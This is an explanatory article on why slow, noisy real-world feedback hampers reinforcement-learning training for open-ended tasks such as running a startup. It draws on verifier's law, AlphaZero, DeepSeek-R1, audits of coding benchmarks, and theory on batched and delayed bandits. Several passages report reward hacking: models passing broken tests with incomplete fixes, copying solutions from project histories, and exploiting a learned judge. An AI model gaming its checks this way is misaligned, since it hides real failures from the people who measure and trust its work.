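# Slow Real-World Feedback in Training AI for Open-Ended Tasks Such as Running a Company

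## How AI learns from feedback, and the example of the startup CEO

Slow real-world feedback makes it harder to train artificial intelligence systems on tasks whose results take months or years to appear. A system that learns by trial and error needs feedback on how well each attempt went. A computer can often check a mathematical proof or a piece of code within seconds, but feedback on how well a company was run may take years, and it partly reflects luck. Running a company is also open-ended, meaning that there are many acceptable ways to do it and no complete automatic check of success.

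Most of the systems at issue are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers build them in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous quantity of text. This gives it wide knowledge, including a good deal about business, because the text includes accounting textbooks and founders' memoirs. But pre-training scores the model only on how accurately it predicts the text, whether or not the advice in a memoir was any good.

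Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The system attempts a task repeatedly and receives a score for each attempt. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the score the reward and the system's way of choosing its actions the policy. A trial is one attempt, from its start until its outcome is known.

*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating practice problems for this kind of training, describes the simplest form of the loop. The training program picks a question and has the model write several answers. A verifier, which is a program that can tell right answers from wrong ones, gives each correct answer a 1 and each incorrect one a 0. The algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the answers that scored 1 more likely, and repeats the process with another question. In mathematics the verifier can compare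 the answer with a known one, and in programming it can run the code against a suite of tests, as *DéjàQ* (2026) describes. Tasks that a program can check in this way are called verifiable tasks.

Suppose a model has to write a function that converts dates like "3 March 2024" to the form 2024-03-03, and the test suite contains forty dates with their correct conversions. The model writes four versions. Three mishandle single-digit days and get a score of 0, while the fourth passes all forty tests and gets a 1. This takes a few seconds, and nobody has to read the code.

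In symbols, let θ stand for the model's adjustable numbers, π for its policy, x for a task from a collection D, y for the model's attempt and r(x, y) for the reward. Training looks for the θ that makes the average reward as large as possible:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

A bare 1 or 0 is a noisy guide to which way θ should move. A common remedy, which *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) sets out, is to compare several attempts at the same task with one another. Out of K attempts, attempt number k gets the weight

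$$A^{(k)}=\frac{r^{(k)}-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)+\epsilon}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over all K rewards and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the date example the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful version gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the first more probable and the other three less so.

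That single number applies to the whole attempt. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that every token in a correct response receives the same reward, so a pointless detour gets as much credit as the line that solved the problem. Over thousands of attempts this mostly averages out, because pointless detours appear in failures too. The comparison also needs more than one attempt at the same task. With a single attempt, the mean is that attempt's own score, so the difference is zero and the algorithm learns nothing. Simpler methods can use the raw reward from a single attempt, but with more noise.

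The same loop can be applied to a business decision. A small firm sells bookkeeping software by annual subscription, and an AI system sets the price. When it raises the price from $200 to $260, revenue climbs in the first month because new customers pay more. Existing customers who resent the rise leave only when their subscriptions run out, up to a year later. By then a competitor has brought out a cheaper product and the firm's best salesperson has quit. The firm could use first-month revenue as r, which is available early but may reward the wrong decision. Revenue after a year is closer to what the owner cares about, but it arrives once, a year late, and it also reflects the competitor's product and the salesperson's departure. The firm could isolate the effect of the price by showing each price to a random half of its customers, which works tolerably well. It can't do the same with a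 decision to enter a new market or replace the head of sales, because there is only one firm.

### The startup argument

In December 2024 Kaj Sotala, a longtime contributor to the online forum LessWrong, started a discussion there titled *What are the strongest arguments for very short timelines?* ("Timelines" are estimates of how soon AI will match people at all kinds of tasks.) Someone in the discussion, apparently Sotala, replied to a forecast that automating research engineering would greatly speed up AI progress. The reply granted that this makes sense for games, mathematics and programming, where a computer can verify the results, but raised the example of a startup CEO. The only way to train an AI for that job may be to have it run a real startup and wait several years to see what happens. The reply contains four difficulties.

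1. The result is late. The algorithm has no final score to learn from until the startup has visibly done well or badly, which takes years where a test suite takes seconds. The calendar time between a decision and the result by which anyone can judge it is the outcome delay.
2. The result is hard to interpret when it does come. A startup's history contains thousands of decisions, and the final outcome doesn't reveal which of them helped. Working that out is the problem of credit assignment. Luck makes it worse, since a sound plan can run into a recession and a poor one can run into a rich buyer.
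3. Somebody has to watch. An AI in charge of a company could do something illegal or grossly immoral, so people would have to monitor it closely, and it could then act no faster than they could review what it was doing.
4. A single trial costs as much as a startup. The writer attached a condition here: the startup doesn't pay back its investment.

When training an AI to run companies, the delay in feedback is harder to reduce than the cost of trials. An AI that ran companies even moderately well would earn back part of the cost of its own training, so trials are hardest to fund early on, while the system is still bad at the job. But its earnings wouldn't make the results arrive sooner. An investor with enough money could start five hundred companies at once, hire a supervisor for each and average out some of the luck across them, but she would still have to wait until the third year to see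 how any of them did that year.

The reply is a thought experiment in a forum comment, with no measurements behind it, and its author hedged the most important claim, writing that there "may not" be another way. The four difficulties apply fully if the smallest thing an AI can learn from is a whole real company, from founding to sale or bankruptcy, but they shrink considerably if it can learn something from a single negotiation or one month of hiring.

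The writer partly conceded this point. Human CEOs bring skills from elsewhere and switch between them as the situation requires, rather than learning the job by running a million companies and getting a score at the end of each. Another participant in Sotala's discussion made a similar point about long tasks in general. People mostly ask someone how to do them, or teach themselves by posing questions and forming theories, and seldom learn by repeating the whole task.

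But knowing which skill to apply when is also a skill, and so is knowing which of ten urgent problems to leave alone. The writer replied that an AI would have to learn this too, "quite possibly" through a lot of feedback from the real world. For example, a founder who can both write code and sell has to decide which to do first, and no test suite can check that choice. The writer's reply seems right, but it leaves open how much feedback the AI would need. It might need feedback from hundreds of companies to learn good priorities, or from only a handful on top of what it already knew. Without data, it's hard to justify more confidence than "quite possibly". A third participant was similarly unsure how far skill would generalise from the training problems that developers can construct in bulk.

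In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan debated an argument similar to the startup one. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, holds that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, and that this limits the speed of AI development. Cotra, who works on forecasting AI, described two sources of the limit: developers have to wait for the data, and people may be reluctant to be test subjects while the system's bugs are being fixed. Narayanan mostly accepted her description. The startup argument leaves out this reluctance, but it would surely apply, because the customers and employees of an AI-run company are part of the trial whether or not they invest in it.

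Narayanan also distinguished tasks where data is hard to collect from tasks where errors do serious harm. In his experience, AI tools that research a question and write a report are more useful than AI agents that shop on the web, because their mistakes do less harm. A reader can discard a bad report, but an agent that buys the wrong thing has already spent the money. Most of a CEO's decisions are ones where errors do serious harm. The startup argument touches on this when it discusses monitoring for illegal or immoral acts, but a lawful contract can also ruin a company.

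Narayanan also objects to the goal of the training, because he isn't convinced that running a company successfully is a capability an AI could simply have. Succeeding in business means having an advantage over competitors, and if one copy of an AI is good at it, they can use copies too. Cotra agreed that the standard for success changes, and expected a company managed by AI to compete with rivals made up of people and AI together. This is a problem for training because a four-year trial measures how well the AI's decisions worked against the competitors of four years ago.

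Cotra and Narayanan did agree on what would count against a speed limit. Cotra asked what would follow if systems trained mostly on games, code and other simulated domains carried their skill over to areas where data is harder to get. Narayanan answered that significant generalisation from games to open-ended tasks would be "very much a point against" his thesis, and so would truly convincing simulations. His thesis is therefore testable in principle, although he thought assessing the results would take human judgment as well as numbers.

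### Long, hard to check, slow to resolve

The startup example combines three properties that are easy to confuse, and each of them can occur without the other two.

A task is long if it takes a lot of work. Translating a large program into another programming language might take an engineer weeks. If the original program came with thorough tests, a computer can check the translation in minutes. The length means that each trial uses more computation and the algorithm has to divide credit for the result among more steps, but nobody has to wait for real-world feedback.

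Other tasks are short but hard for a program to check. Writing a tactful two-sentence reply to a furious customer takes a minute, and a reader can see at once whether the tone is right, but a program has no answer key to check it against. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) distinguishes mathematics and code, which allow exact verification, from the many instruction-following tasks that have no single exact test of correctness. The lack of an exact test is a considerable loss because, according to the paper, exact checks are reliable and give the model no direct way to manipulate its reward. Finding out whether the customer renews next spring is a separate problem, which does require waiting.

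Other tasks are difficult only because their results take a long time to arrive. One example is forecasting whether a certain bridge will open to traffic by the end of 2028. The forecast takes a minute to make and one look at the news to check, but the wait in between is more than two years, and a faster computer can't shorten it.

Running a startup has all three properties, which makes it a vivid example but a poor diagnostic. If an AI trained on real startups did the job badly, researchers could not tell from the failure alone which property was responsible. The same caution applies to improvements. When AI systems get better at week-long programming jobs that come with tests, that is progress on length, but only weak evidence about tasks with slow results. A better automatic judge of customer letters is progress on checking, but the firm still has to wait to see whether customers renew.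 Some results in programming are slow too. A design can pass every test today and make each later change take twice as much work, which the programmers discover a year or two later.

Each of the four difficulties in the startup argument needs its own evidence on whether it is a fixed limit or something developers can reduce. Price and supervision look reducible at first sight, though the amounts needed could be very large. The problems of luck and credit depend on how many trials there are and how much anyone can learn from what happens inside each one. The delay looks the most like a fixed limit, because nobody can speed up a company's third year. But training may not have to wait that long if something visible in the first month predicts the third year well enough to learn from.

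## Why games, mathematics and programming give fast feedback

### How a computer checks an attempt

The rules of chess determine who won, so a program can score its own games. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with no knowledge beyond the rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). It began with random moves and learned by self-play, in which the same program plays both sides.

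For every position, AlphaZero's neural network outputs a probability p for each legal move and an estimate v of how the game will end. The program uses both to guide a search of 800 simulated continuations, and then picks a move. When the game is over, it applies the rules to the final position and records the result z as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then reduces the error

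$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\sum_a s_a\log p_a$$

where s_a is the share of the search that went to move a. (The full formula adds a small penalty on large network parameters.) The first term pulls the estimate v towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search favoured.

The result arrives only at the end of the game, but it serves as a target for every position along the way. After enough games, v estimates fairly well who is winning at move 20. AlphaZero could play enough games because it spent only about 40 milliseconds on each move in chess training, so a game of 100 moves took about four seconds. It played 44 million games in nine hours, or roughly 1,360 a second, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. Almost all of that computation went into playing, since reading off the result takes very little. Nobody had to know what a good move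 looks like, either. In Go, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, no scientist had found rules of thumb that worked, and programs had to learn from records of play or from self-play.

Mathematics has no winner, so training needs another check, and the easiest is an answer key. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on 26,000 problems with known answers. DeepSeek left out proofs because they are hard to check. A weakness of answer matching is that a bad argument ending in the right number also earns a reward of 1.

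An answer can be quick to check even when the problem is very hard. A typical problem in FrontierMath, a collection written by expert mathematicians, takes a researcher several hours. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model submits its answer as a small program that may run for at most 30 seconds during scoring.

A proof assistant such as Lean can check mathematical proofs. The mathematician or model writes every step in a formal language, and the software accepts the proof only if each step follows from what came before. This works even on problems that nobody has solved. *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes problems whose answers a program can check directly from problems whose answers can be checked only with privileged information, such as an answer key. Somebody still has to translate the theorem into Lean correctly, or the software will accept a valid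 proof of the wrong statement.

Code is usually checked by running it against tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how this works for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while the rest already passed and should still pass. The patch counts as correct only if every test passes.

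Slow feedback can slow progress even on programming tasks that a computer can check. Running a large project's tests takes longer than comparing two numbers. DeepSeek's engineers hid some of the delay by scheduling slow checks to run while the system did other work. But *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the model's modest gains on software engineering to long evaluation times, which kept DeepSeek from using much reinforcement learning on those tasks.

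### Verifier's law

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, generalised from cases like these in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Some tasks, such as a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Others are the reverse. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make training easy. They can be applied to a formal proof, a software patch and a company strategy:

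| Wei's property | Proof in Lean | Patch with tests | Company strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Mostly, though engineers argue about design | Partly: owners and staff may want different things |
| A check takes seconds | Usually | Sometimes; large test suites take longer | No, it takes years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes, with enough computers | Barely: a firm follows one strategy at a time |
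| The check closely tracks quality | Yes | Only as well as the tests do | Poorly, because luck and competitors intervene |
| Solutions can be ranked by degree | No, a proof is valid or it isn't | Somewhat, by the share of tests passed | Yes, in money |

Wei doesn't rate these tasks, and the middle column is debatable. The company strategy does best on the last property, because we can rank any two outcomes by profit. This is also the property that training can most easily do without. Wei observes that most benchmarks lack it, and that averaging many right-or-wrong results still gives a graded score.

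He argues that the law holds because a neural network learns by many small adjustments, and fast, accurate checks allow a great many of them, each based on a lot of information. He says progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster there.

Wei points out that people can also make a task easier to check by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a good set of tests. For its competition programming problems, DeepSeek had a model write programs that generate test cases. It then used correct solutions to throw out faulty tests, and incorrect solutions to find the tests that caught mistakes. After that, each check took little work. It's hard to see how anyone could prepare checks for a company strategy in the same way, because there is no stock of strategies known to be correct for a given firm in a given year.

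Wei's law is more useful as a rule of thumb than as a strict law. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far, and that most of them are easy to verify. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks struggle to become popular, so there are few to compare with. His claim that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify is also hard to disprove, because a defender can always say that AI just needs more time.

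Problems with checkable answers can still be too hard for current AI systems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 unsolved conjectures to prove or disprove in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them (3%), and the other four systems resolved none. Even a perfect checker doesn't help training much on such problems, because when every attempt scores 0, the algorithm has no better attempt to reinforce.

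### What fast checking bought

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a champion chess program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version lost no games in a 100-game match. AlphaZero used computing power and a very large number of games in place of the decades of human chess knowledge that Stockfish relied on. Silver and colleagues also applied the algorithm to shogi and Go, where it beat the leading programs within hours.

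Language models gained a lot from answer matching. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with checkable rewards alone, and its score on a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training used about 5.3 million scored answers, with 512 in each of 10,400 steps. For the final DeepSeek-R1 model, DeepSeek also used a learned judge to score general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 steps, because with more steps the model may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

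Scores on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, have risen quickly since then. The tier opened in July 2025 with 50 problems. The best score on the day it was announced was 6.25%, according to a question on the prediction market Manifold, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31%, up from a previous best of 19%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro then scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI claims 98% for its September model in *GPT-6 Astra*. On 12 September the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra had solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

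The first and last scores aren't strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see some of the problems. That doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI can see and 55% of those Epoch withholds. However, Epoch's comparison predates Astra.

Easy verification is part of the usual explanation for AI's progress in mathematics. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, published in October 2026, points out that answers in mathematics are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes. But fast checking is not the only factor, since OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pre-training as well as reinforcement learning. The Mint article also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model has solved a Millennium Prize Problem and several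 hundred other open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom, following the mathematician Terence Tao, warn that companies announce successes but not failures, so the success rate is unknown.

### Faults in the tests

Software tests are much less reliable than the rules of chess. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, since the audit covered problems that models struggled with, but it is at least about 16%. An earlier review, in which three experts examined every problem, had missed these faults.

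The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the problem description. One problem's tests look for a function named get_annotation, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Models sometimes passed such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description omitted. The model had apparently learned about it from the project's release notes during training.

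OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% were unsolvable. Yet the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can't reach 80.3% without passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks can be passed with an incomplete fix because their tests check too little. Models can also pass by copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' stored histories.

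The audits covered only benchmarks, but training sets built in much the same way probably have the same faults. DeepSeek's training set, for example, included 8,000 bug-fixing problems built from public bug reports and their tests. In training, a test that fails correct code discourages good work, and a test that checks too little encourages reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what it was meant to measure.

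Faulty checks are at least quick to repair in these domains. When Epoch AI found a fault in its grader for one Tier 4 problem, it regraded the answers that models had already given, according to the change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. A company that discovers it has been measuring the wrong thing for three years can't rerun those years with a better measure.

Even with sound tests, the gains from training can look larger than they are. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) accepts that this kind of training works but argues that many published results overstate its benefits. Researchers often give the trained model many tries at each problem and the original model only one or five. The gap often shrinks when both models get the same number of tries, which suggests that training mostly made good answers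 more frequent and added few that the original model couldn't produce. The evidence is mixed, though, because some longer training runs have produced solutions that repeated sampling from the original model did not.

Trained models also guess more. On one set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1 left only 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions that both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), but its accuracy on the questions that only R1 attempted was modest. A reward of 1 or 0 would encourage guessing, because "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer.

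The dispute over equal tries matters less for a company than it might seem. Sixty-four tries are useful only if something can pick out the good one, and in mathematics the checker does that. An owner with 64 proposed strategies has no checker and can follow only one, so she would benefit from a model that gives the good strategy first, even if training had taught it nothing new.

### Checkable parts of a job

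One of Wei's examples of work that is easy to check is a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write, though any layperson can quickly see that it works. But a layperson who sees the photos load still can't tell whether programmers will be able to change the code next year, or whether people want another photo-sharing site.

OpenAI encountered this gap in its second audit. SWE-bench Pro takes its problems from projects where contributors and maintainers often discussed a change at length, and its tests were meant to validate the particular change they made. The tests check the code but not the engineers' work in deciding what it should do. The same is true in mathematics. Lean can confirm a proof, but Bloom chose the 68 conjectures from 652 open problems by judging how interesting and difficult they were. Games are an exception because winning under the rules is the whole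 task.

A program can also check some of a company's work, such as whether the accounts balance or whether a delivery schedule exceeds drivers' legal hours. AI systems could become very good at these tasks without becoming good at deciding whether to open a second warehouse. Developers can have another model grade the warehouse plan against a list of criteria, but the grade is only that model's judgment and may not match how the warehouse turns out.

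## Waiting for results: how delay limits learning

A company that opens a second warehouse may need years to find out whether that was a good idea, and running five hundred companies at once wouldn't bring the answer any sooner. Training therefore depends on both the number of trials and the number of rounds, where a round is one batch of trials followed by one adjustment of the policy. More money can pay for more trials in each round, but it can't add rounds, because each one has to wait for the results of the one before.

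If Y is the calendar time available and D is the outcome delay, the number of complete rounds R is at most

$$R \le \frac{Y}{D}$$

An outcome that takes three years allows one round of feedback in that time, while a check that takes ten minutes allows six rounds an hour, or 157,680 over the same three years.

Current training methods use many rounds of feedback. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 10,400 steps, each using about 500 results. If each result came from running a startup for three years, with all the startups in a step running at the same time, the training would take 31,200 years.

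Starting a new group of companies every month eventually produces new results every month, but each improvement to the AI still takes three years to test. Suppose the first group starts in January 2027. Its three-year results arrive in January 2030, and by then 35 more groups have started without any final results to learn from. After that, the AI can improve every month as new results arrive. But the group that starts in January 2030 is the first that can use any of these results, and nobody will know whether it did better until January 2033.

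### How much one result can teach

A long trial also provides little information for its length. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, quantified this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He measured information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so at the start of pre-training each token supplies at most about 16 bits. Once the model knows how common each token is, this falls to about 11 bits. Late in pre-training, the model can guess most tokens from the text before them, and each one supplies only about 3 bits. Ord compared this with GPT-4's size. Its roughly 10¹² parameters take up about 3×10¹³ bits, which is also about 3 bits for each of the roughly 10¹³ tokens it trained on.

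In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail trial supplies at most 1 bit, however long it is. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail result gives an average of 1 bit of information when the chance of success is 50%, 0.47 bits when it is 10% and 0.08 bits when it is 1%. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per competition mathematics problem in its first version and about 23,000 in a later one, so Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable minimum. That gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guessed a million output tokens per trial, which gives at most 0.000001 bits per token. Late pre-training supplies 30,000 times as much information per token as the first figure and 3 million times as much as the second.

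Ord quotes the programmer Steve Newman, who had made the same point about calendar time in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*. Newman estimated that training yields roughly one bit per task attempted, which is workable while most tasks take seconds or minutes. For month-long projects, he wrote, "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." That rate applies only to a developer who runs one project at a time. Running 10,000 projects in parallel could yield up to 10,000 bits a month, but all from the same round of attempts.

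Newman also doubted that splitting long projects into subtasks would solve the problem. A programmer who finishes one part of a project understands the rest a little better, and twenty small insights may lead her to rethink the whole design. If a separate AI agent does each part and then loses its memory, those insights disappear.

Ord noted that his figures are ceilings, and that a model may learn less in either kind of training. He also noted that a graded reward can carry more than one bit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32, though he doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. A company's profit is a graded result, so three years of trading would supply more information than a pass or fail, but probably not thousands of times more.

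He also pointed out that bits differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always worth knowing, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum seldom is. This caveat seems to matter a great deal, because counting bits alone would not have predicted how much DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved. Its 5.3 million scored answers contained at most 5.3 million bits, which a model late in pre-training would get from about 1.8 million tokens, or a shelf of novels. Yet those answers raised its competition mathematics score by 62 percentage points.

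Ord hypothesizes that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in great depth, so the shortage of information shows up as a lack of breadth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems fit this explanation, since training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. If he is right, the shortage would hinder training for a broad job like running a company more than it did for mathematics. But longer training tasks haven't visibly slowed progress. Ord later argued that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computation to match the improvement from 100 times more computation at the time of use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) called that framing useful but the data behind it thin.

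### How few rounds could be enough

Mathematicians have studied learning with very few rounds, and their results are encouraging for simple choices. The usual model is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among K options, each giving a random reward around its own fixed average. Regret is how much less total reward the learner gets than someone who always picks the best option.

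Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, asked what happens when the learner makes n choices in only M batches and sees the results at the end of each batch. Their method tries every remaining option equally often, drops the clearly worse ones after each batch, and uses only the best survivor in the last. Leaving out logarithmic factors, its worst-case regret is

$$\sqrt{K}\;n^{1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

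They also proved that no other method with the same number of batches can do much better. The second factor shrinks quickly with the first few batches:

| Batches | Exponent of n | Second factor for a million choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | about 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | about 1,600 |
| No limit | 1/2 | 1,000 |

A learner with four batches does nearly as well as one that sees each result immediately. With three-year outcomes, four batches require three waits, or nine years, which is slow but far better than 31,200. A stricter standard requires the learner to lose much less when one option is clearly the best. Meeting it takes on the order of log n batches for n choices, or about 14 for a million. An earlier analysis, *Batched bandit problems* (2015), noted that clinical trials often have far fewer batches than that. Companies with three-year outcomes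 would too.

The theorem assumes independent results and a fixed list of options whose average rewards never change. A company has no such list, because the best plan for its second year may be one that nobody could have thought of before seeing the first. Trial companies in the same market take customers from one another, so their results aren't independent. A million trials would also require a million companies. With 500 companies and 1,000 candidate strategies, at least half the strategies would never be tried. The theorem is much better suited to choosing among five subscription prices than to choosing what business to be in.

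A learner may need many rounds of feedback when it has many things to adjust at once. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) studies the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped landscape in many dimensions. The learner can query many points in each round, but this hardly reduces the number of rounds it needs unless the number of queries per round grows faster than any power of the number of dimensions. Roughly, the learner needs the answers from one round to know where to look in the next. *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* (2026) proves a similar limit for landscapes that need not be perfect bowls.

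These worst-case results apply only in very high dimensions. In the 2026 theorem, the number of dimensions may have to grow with the fourteenth power of the ratio between the landscape's maximum steepness and the required precision. A ratio of 10 would mean about a hundred trillion dimensions. Nobody has shown that business strategy resembles these hard cases, even though a CEO has many things to adjust.

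A company also develops in stages, and a learner can't study the later stages until some of its trials reach them. In this research, a deployment is a period in which one fixed policy collects data in the world. In *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, Matsushima and Furuta (2020) trained simulated robots with only 5 to 10 deployments, whereas standard methods use hundreds to millions. Between deployments, their algorithm fitted several models of the environment to the collected data and used them to improve the policy.

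Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, proved that such small numbers can't be a general rule. For a task with H stages, d features and N trials per deployment, the number of deployments needed in the worst case is at least of the order of

$$\frac{H}{\lceil \log_d(NH)\rceil}$$

Because of the logarithm, extra trials help very little. If d is 10, running ten times as many trials extends the learner's reach by about one stage per deployment. Huang and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment in several stages. If the first stage doesn't work, patients may leave, and the doctors collect too little data to improve the second. Similarly, if every trial company runs out of money before it hires a tenth employee, the AI won't learn how to manage two hundred people from another 10,000 such companies. A developer could escape the limit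 by trying every combination of choices, but with ten choices at each of twenty stages there are 10²⁰ combinations.

The proof assumes that weighted sums of known features determine what happens next and what reward it brings. Nobody has such features for companies, which makes the real problem harder. But the proof also keeps the policy fixed during each deployment, whereas a company could update its AI after every stage. Huang and colleagues add that the limit can shrink if trials start from states throughout the task. An investor could arrange this by buying existing companies of every size and putting the AI in charge. The AI would then practice managing two hundred people straight away, but it wouldn't learn whether its own early decisions could have built a company that large.

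### Results that arrive out of date

The monthly groups of companies raise a different problem, because the learner keeps making decisions while earlier results are outstanding. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) found that the harm from delay depends on whether the world stays the same. If outcomes are random draws from a distribution that never changes, delay only adds a loss that depends on how many results are outstanding at once. An advertiser waiting for 36 clicks out of a million would hardly notice the delay, but someone who starts a group of companies every month for ten years makes 36 of her 120 decisions before the first result arrives.

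*Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) shows that the added loss from delay can be larger when each option's average reward depends on features that the options share, as two business plans might share a price or a sales channel. In that case, the loss grows with the square root of the number of features, so 100 features make it about ten times larger.

If outcomes can change in any way, delay multiplies the regret instead. Joulani and colleagues handle this case by rotating among several separate learners, each of which waits for its own result before deciding again. With monthly decisions and a delay of 36 months, this takes 37 learners, each deciding about once every three years. For a typical learning method, whose regret grows with the square root of the number of decisions, the guaranteed limit on regret becomes about six times as high as it would be without delay.

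Change does more damage when results are slow. Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, point out that if the world changes about as fast as results arrive, the results are already obsolete and learning from them is impossible. Markets are usually somewhere between that extreme and not changing at all. A pricing strategy that worked against the competitors of 2027 may fail against those of 2030, but some lessons last longer, since companies that run out of cash will presumably still fail in 2030.

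Vernade and colleagues also found a way to learn in a changing market by using early signals whose relation to the final result stays the same. For example, the share of customers who log in every week might predict renewals as well in 2030 as in 2027. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, worked out how much this helps. With K options and a delay of d, regret over n decisions grows roughly as √((K+d)n). If the relation is stable and the number of possible signals, S, is smaller than d, S replaces d in the formula. With 10 options, a delay of 36 months and 5 possible signals, regret falls by about 43%. If the relation can change arbitrarily, the signals don't help.

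The AI also changes during the wait. Ord cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which the length of software task that AI could complete doubled every seven months. At that rate, it grows about 35-fold in three years, so a result that arrives in 2030 reflects decisions by a much weaker system than the one then available. Facts about customers, such as how many leave when the price rises by 30%, may still be useful, but facts about the AI itself go out of date much faster. If the 2027 system lost money by letting copies of itself negotiate with suppliers, that is weak evidence about whether the 2030 system should do the same. The owner would probably also install better models along the way, so the final result would reflect several different systems.

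Rapid progress also makes very long training runs uneconomic. Epoch AI estimates that a run shouldn't last more than about nine months, because a developer who starts later has better algorithms and chips. It assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, or 4.05-fold together. A run that starts s years from now and ends t years from now then achieves an amount of effective training proportional to

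$$4.05^{\,s}\,(t-s)$$

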